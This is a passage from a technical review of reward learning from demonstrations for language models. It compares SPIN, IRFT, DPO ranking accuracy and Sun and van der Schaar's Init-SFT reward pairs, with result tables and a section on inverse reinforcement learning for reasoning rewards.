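These results count against the paper's explanation of the Anthropic-HH test. SPIN contrasts demonstrations with the model's samples just as IRFT does, but its reward was no more accurate than that of SFT. IRFT's improvement came with more frequent sampling, and the theory of the contrast gives no reason to expect a 13-point gain from that change. On benchmarks, IRFT and SPIN differed by less than a point.

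The two lowest scores are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Reversing every judgement of the SFT reward would give an accuracy of 57.4% (ignoring ties), which is higher than IRFT's. A reward that is reliably wrong tracks some feature associated with rejection, possibly length again. If fine-tuning lowers the average log-probability of other models' text by 0.01 per token, a response that is 100 tokens longer loses one nat of reward. A small change in the opposite direction would favour the longer response, so the jump from 42.8% to 55.6% need not mean that IRFT's reward measures quality better.

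Wulfmeier and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an SFT model's implicit reward and its task scores, though their online method, which used a different loss, did better.

### Ranking after training on human preferences

Training a model directly on labelled pairs often fails to make it rank them correctly. Angelica Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracies below 60% for a range of preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, on most of the common datasets. They also calculated the accuracy each model would have on the AlpacaFarm pairs if training had optimised its objective perfectly. The median over a range of β was between 93% and 99%, compared with the 40% to 42% they observed.

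Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss can fall a long way without changing the ranking. If the reference policy favours the wrong response by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss is at or below

log(1 + e^(−βc))

At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.69 for c = 0, 0.31 for c = 10 and 0.018 for c = 40. SPIN and IRFT use the same loss, so the threshold also applies to their pairs of a demonstration and a sample. In the earlier example, c was 40 and the loss of 0.20 was above the threshold, so the sample was still more likely than the demonstration.

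To see how often rankings change in practice, Angelica Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic-HH with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three seeds for each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the training-set pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

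The positive gap that Li and colleagues report is compatible with this finding, though it seems surprising because their models were never trained on rejected responses and the test pairs were new. A large gap on a minority of pairs can make the overall gap positive even when ranking accuracy is low. Reporting ranking accuracy for the same three models would show whether this happened.

A model that gets better at ranking responses does not necessarily get better at writing them. Angelica Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 prompts from the training set. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

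They then varied the influence of the reference policy by multiplying its term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A stronger reference term made rankings harder to correct but kept ranking accuracy and win rate moving together. They speculate that this is because widening the margin too far damages the text-generation ability the model acquired in pretraining.

### Recognising the author instead of the quality

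A reward model trained to separate demonstrations from samples may learn to recognise an expert's habitual phrase instead of quality. Suppose 90% of an expert's responses open with a polite phrase and 1% of the policy's samples do. A reward model that checks only for this phrase, and guesses when it appears in both responses or neither, identifies the demonstration 94.5% of the time. The same reward model is only 50% accurate on preference pairs in which both responses come from a third model that uses the phrase 1% of the time regardless of quality.

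High discriminator accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a good reward. In the stored-negatives experiments by Ma and colleagues, for example, the discriminators identified the teacher's response about 90% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how well they would rank two responses by the same student.

Sun and van der Schaar call this problem heterogeneity. Demonstrations usually come from people or a stronger model, whose verbs or format may differ from the policy's in ways unrelated to quality. Reinforcement learning would then teach the policy the expert's style. They expect the problem to be worse after SFT, because SFT has already removed some of the differences in quality, so differences in style make up more of what remains.

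They solve this by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the reward model to prefer samples from the SFT model, π_SFT, to samples from the initial model, π₀. Both sets of responses come from versions of the same network, so they contain fewer clues to their source. The table compares this choice with the two obvious alternatives and gives the score an ideal reward model would learn from each.

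| Name | Better response | Worse response | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | Demonstration | Initial model's sample | log(π_E/π₀) |
| SFT-Demo | Demonstration | SFT model's sample | log(π_E/π_SFT) |
| Init-SFT | SFT model's sample | Initial model's sample | log(π_SFT/π₀) |

The Init-Demo score is the sum of the SFT-Demo and Init-SFT scores. SFT-Demo captures everything that SFT did not learn, including traits that the policy's network may be unable to reproduce. Init-SFT captures only what SFT did learn, so it excludes many mannerisms, but also any real quality in the demonstrations that SFT missed. It still includes any mannerism that the SFT model copied.

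RFT and GAD also use the SFT-Demo arrangement, since their policies go through SFT before the reward model's main training begins. Sun and van der Schaar's argument applies most directly to RFT, because its reward model trains only once. GAD's discriminator keeps training, so it should stop rewarding a mannerism once the student has adopted it. A mannerism the student can't adopt would remain a distraction.

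### Results with the alternative pairs

Sun and van der Schaar tested the reward models on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic-HH, with demonstrations written by GPT-4. The policy was GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. They used best-of-N sampling rather than reinforcement learning. The SFT model generates N responses, the reward model selects one, and the quality of the selected responses is the test of the reward model. This avoids the instabilities of policy training.

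According to independent public reward models, Init-SFT selected better responses than Init-Demo and SFT-Demo. It also did at least as well as a reward model trained on human preference pairs. GPT-4 then compared the selected responses with each other and with those of the SFT model. Each cell gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the first-named method.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
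|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT against the SFT model | 67.7 / 14.7 / 17.6 | 93.2 / 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Human preferences against the SFT model | 48.6 / 26.0 / 25.4 | 94.3 / 3.6 / 2.1 |
| Init-SFT against human preferences | 42.2 / 35.1 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 29.8 / 38.3 |

The uncertainties are at most 1.8 points, so Init-SFT was clearly better than the human-preference reward model on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. Choosing a sample at random would be no better than generating a single response, so selection helps only if the reward carries information about what the judge likes. The large wins over the SFT model are therefore good evidence that a reward learned without preference labels can rank a model's own responses.

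The comparison with human preferences is less certain. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have favoured outputs that resembled its own style, which is the problem the method was meant to avoid. The human-preference reward model had no such advantage. The agreement of the public reward models reduces this concern, but they may favour the same style as GPT-4.

An ideal Init-SFT reward would need no training, because log(π_SFT/π₀) can be computed directly from the two language models. The trained classifier can improve on this formula only by being simpler, the benefit that Swamy and colleagues' generation–verification gap predicts. Selecting by the Init-SFT score also pushes the SFT model further in the direction SFT already took, much as Li, Vu and colleagues did by subtracting an earlier checkpoint's log-probabilities. Sun and van der Schaar call this extrapolation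 and see it as a way to outperform the demonstrator.

On harmlessness, their comparison with SPIN gives the following average scores from a public reward model.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 demonstrations | 1.704 |
| SFT | 1.785 |
| SPIN, three iterations | 1.753, 1.747, 1.769 |
| Init-SFT, best of 10 samples | 2.171 |
| Init-SFT, best of 50 samples | 2.333 |

In this table, SPIN surpasses the demonstrations, though by less than SFT does. This contradicts Sun and van der Schaar's conclusion that SPIN cannot surpass them, but the demonstrations may score low because GPT-4 refused some of the test prompts. Three iterations of contrast with the model's own samples did not improve on SFT, which is the more relevant result. Init-SFT leads SPIN partly because it uses 10 to 50 samples for every answer, which SPIN does not need.

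One of their simpler experiments supports the contrast more strongly. They ran DPO with the GPT-4 demonstration as the preferred response and the initial model's sample as the rejected one. The resulting model scored higher on both tasks than one trained with DPO on human preference pairs. The quality of the demonstrations could explain this, since the GPT-4 responses were probably much better than the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH. SFT on the preferred Anthropic-HH responses made a negligible improvement, which suggests they make poor demonstrations. Li and colleagues used the same kind of demonstrations in their gap experiment, but kept only the highest-scoring ones.

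### Rewards for reasoning

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because pairs can be labelled by checking the answers instead of asking an annotator. If one policy writes both the correct and the incorrect solution, the model also cannot rank them by recognising who wrote each. The knockout tournaments run by Cai and colleagues, in which the critic judged the policy's own answers without seeing the expert's, come close to this design. The resulting gains in accuracy are stronger evidence of learning about correctness than any result on chat data, where the judge's taste and the demonstrator's style are difficult to separate. But the critic writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so some of the gain may come from checking the working afresh. Repeating the tournament with the critic as it was before training would show how much the demonstrations contributed.

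Two further papers, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *rePIRL* (2026), apply IRL to reasoning. *rePIRL* uses expert solutions without step-level labels to learn a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its outcome. The paper argues for learning an explicit reward because developers can reuse it. For example, if an expert's solutions are correct but full of redundant steps, developers could add a length penalty to the learned reward and train a policy that reasons more briefly.

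Reusing a learned reward in this way is harder than using it for imitation. A policy trained with the length penalty will write short solutions that the expert never wrote, and the reward has to score the correct ones above the incorrect ones. A reward that has learned which steps are valid can be combined with the penalty, but one that has learned to favour long solutions because the expert wrote them will counteract it. Both rewards could be equally accurate at picking the expert's solution, so the useful test is on pairs of short solutions, one correct and one incorrect, written by the same policy.
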